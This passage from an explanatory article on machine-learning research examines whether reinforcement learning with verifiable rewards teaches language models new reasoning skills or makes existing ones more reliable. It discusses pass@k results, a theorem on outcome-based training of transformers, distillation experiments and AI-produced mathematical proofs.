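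Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the productive range the model's "edge of competence", meaning problems that the model usually fails on one attempt but sometimes solves when given many. They argue that this reconciles the earlier results, because Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and code that pre-training had covered well, while the studies with large gains used tasks that it had barely covered. Their explanation is plausible, but the pre-training data of Qwen and Llama isn't public, so outsiders can't check how well it covered a particular benchmark.

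Training can raise a model's pass@128 on longer problems, and let it solve problems that were out of reach before, just by making it more reliable at steps it already knows, without teaching it a new method. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 70% of the time, it solves the whole problem in about 0.08% of attempts, and its pass@128 is about 10%. If training raises the figure per step to 90%, it solves the problem in 12% of attempts, and its pass@128 is practically 100%.

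The researchers also tested whether skills carry over to a new setting. Pre-training covered zoo problems of every length but only the simplest school problems, with two operations. RLVR then used zoo and school problems equally. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the model didn't learn to solve long school problems. At 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

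The 1% threshold isn't a general rule. When the 0.1% included school problems of every length, the model could solve school problems after RLVR on zoo problems alone. Transfer probably depends on whether pre-training has taught the model enough about a setting to apply its existing skills there.

Pre-training also affected how much RLVR could improve a model. Models whose pre-training included more of the harder problems did better both before and after RLVR, but gained less from it. When pre-training included a moderate share of these problems, RLVR raised pass@128 on the longest problems by more than 22 points.

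The researchers also divided a fixed amount of computation between RLVR and mid-training on problems near the edge of the model's competence. Combining the two beat RLVR alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending a fifth of the computation on RLVR gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while the hardest problems benefited from a larger share for RLVR. With more total computation, however, RLVR alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. Mid-training may therefore save computation without being necessary for the gains.

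### A theorem about rewards and easy examples

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewards for final answers can teach a transformer a step-by-step method. In the paper's task, the input lists the links of two separate chains of $n$ nodes each, in any order, and names a starting node. The model has to find the end of the starting node's chain. Like the cup problem, this task probably requires a trace when $n$ is large.

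The theorem concerns a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. At first, the model is somewhat more likely to step forward along a chain than backward, and it sometimes jumps to the other chain. It earns a reward if it reaches the right end first, whatever route it took. If a fixed share of the training examples start close to the end and some others start far from it, the model learns to step forward almost every time. Training time grows only in proportion to $n^2$, and the learned method works from any starting node.

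Without examples that start near the end, learning time would grow exponentially with $n$, because long attempts produce almost no useful signal. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of jumping at each step and otherwise moves forward, and that once it has jumped, it is equally likely to finish at either end. It then finds the right end 86% of the time from three steps away, but only 50.3% of the time from 50 steps away. Slightly better steps barely change the second figure, so the rewards do little to reinforce them.

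Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations. They tested all the models below on problems at difficulty level 15.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| Even mixture of 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Even mixture of 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The last model had never trained on problems as hard as those in the test. Training only on very easy problems also failed. This fits Zhang, Neubig and Yue's finding that their models learned little from easy problems because they had already mastered them in pre-training.

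The theorem partly supports both sides of the dispute. RLVR greatly changes what the model can do by turning a weak tendency into a reliable method that works on much longer problems. But the proof assumes that the model already tends to step forward before RLVR, and it doesn't show how a model without that tendency could acquire it.

### When distillation extends the range

Yue and colleagues' distilled model scored higher than its base model at every $k$ they tested, and steering experiments also suggest that distillation changes more than RLVR does. Kim and colleagues asked whether such gains come from the teacher's way of reasoning or from knowledge that the student lacked. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two distilled versions. DeepSeek had trained one on its 800,000 samples, and Kim and colleagues trained the other on traces from QwQ-32B, using only questions that the base model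 had solved at least once in 256 attempts.

DeepSeek's version scored 70.0% on AIME 2025 at pass@256, four problems more than the base model's 56.7%. The base model was still at 56.7% after 512 attempts. The second version was more accurate than the base model on MATH500 (68% against 60%), but its advantage disappeared with more attempts per problem. Of the 18 MATH500 problems that the base model had solved one to four times, the second version failed to solve seven, more than luck would normally explain, and DeepSeek's version failed to solve two.

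Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends a model's range only when it brings new knowledge. But their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. The second version also learned from a different teacher, had at most 30,000 traces, and saw none of the problems that the base model had always failed. Any of these differences could explain the result. The last is especially interesting because Cai and colleagues' models improved after training on fewer than 110 traces for problems chosen because they were nearly or completely out of reach.

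The finding shows that imitating a stronger model isn't enough to extend the range of problems a model can solve. Distillation on the wrong problems can have much the same effect as RLVR, making a model more accurate on problems it could already solve.

### Problems that nobody had solved

By late 2026, AI models had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Aaronson discusses one example from November, OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Fortnow discusses another, OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Reinforcement learning is a major part of how both companies train their reasoning models.

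These results avoid two of the problems with using benchmarks as evidence of ability. The models couldn't have memorised the proofs from pre-training data, because nobody had written them, and a long proof is far harder to guess than a three-digit number. A proof checker can also pick out a correct proof among many failed attempts, so a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts is valuable, and pass@k at large $k$ is a practical measure here.

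The proofs don't show which stage of training made them possible. To find out, someone would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts, and compare the results. Comparing a developer's newest model with an older one wouldn't be enough, because their pre-training, traces, rewards and software may all differ.

Even a direct comparison could be hard to interpret. Small errors compound over a long proof, so a base model might never find a correct one even if it could already carry out every kind of step involved.
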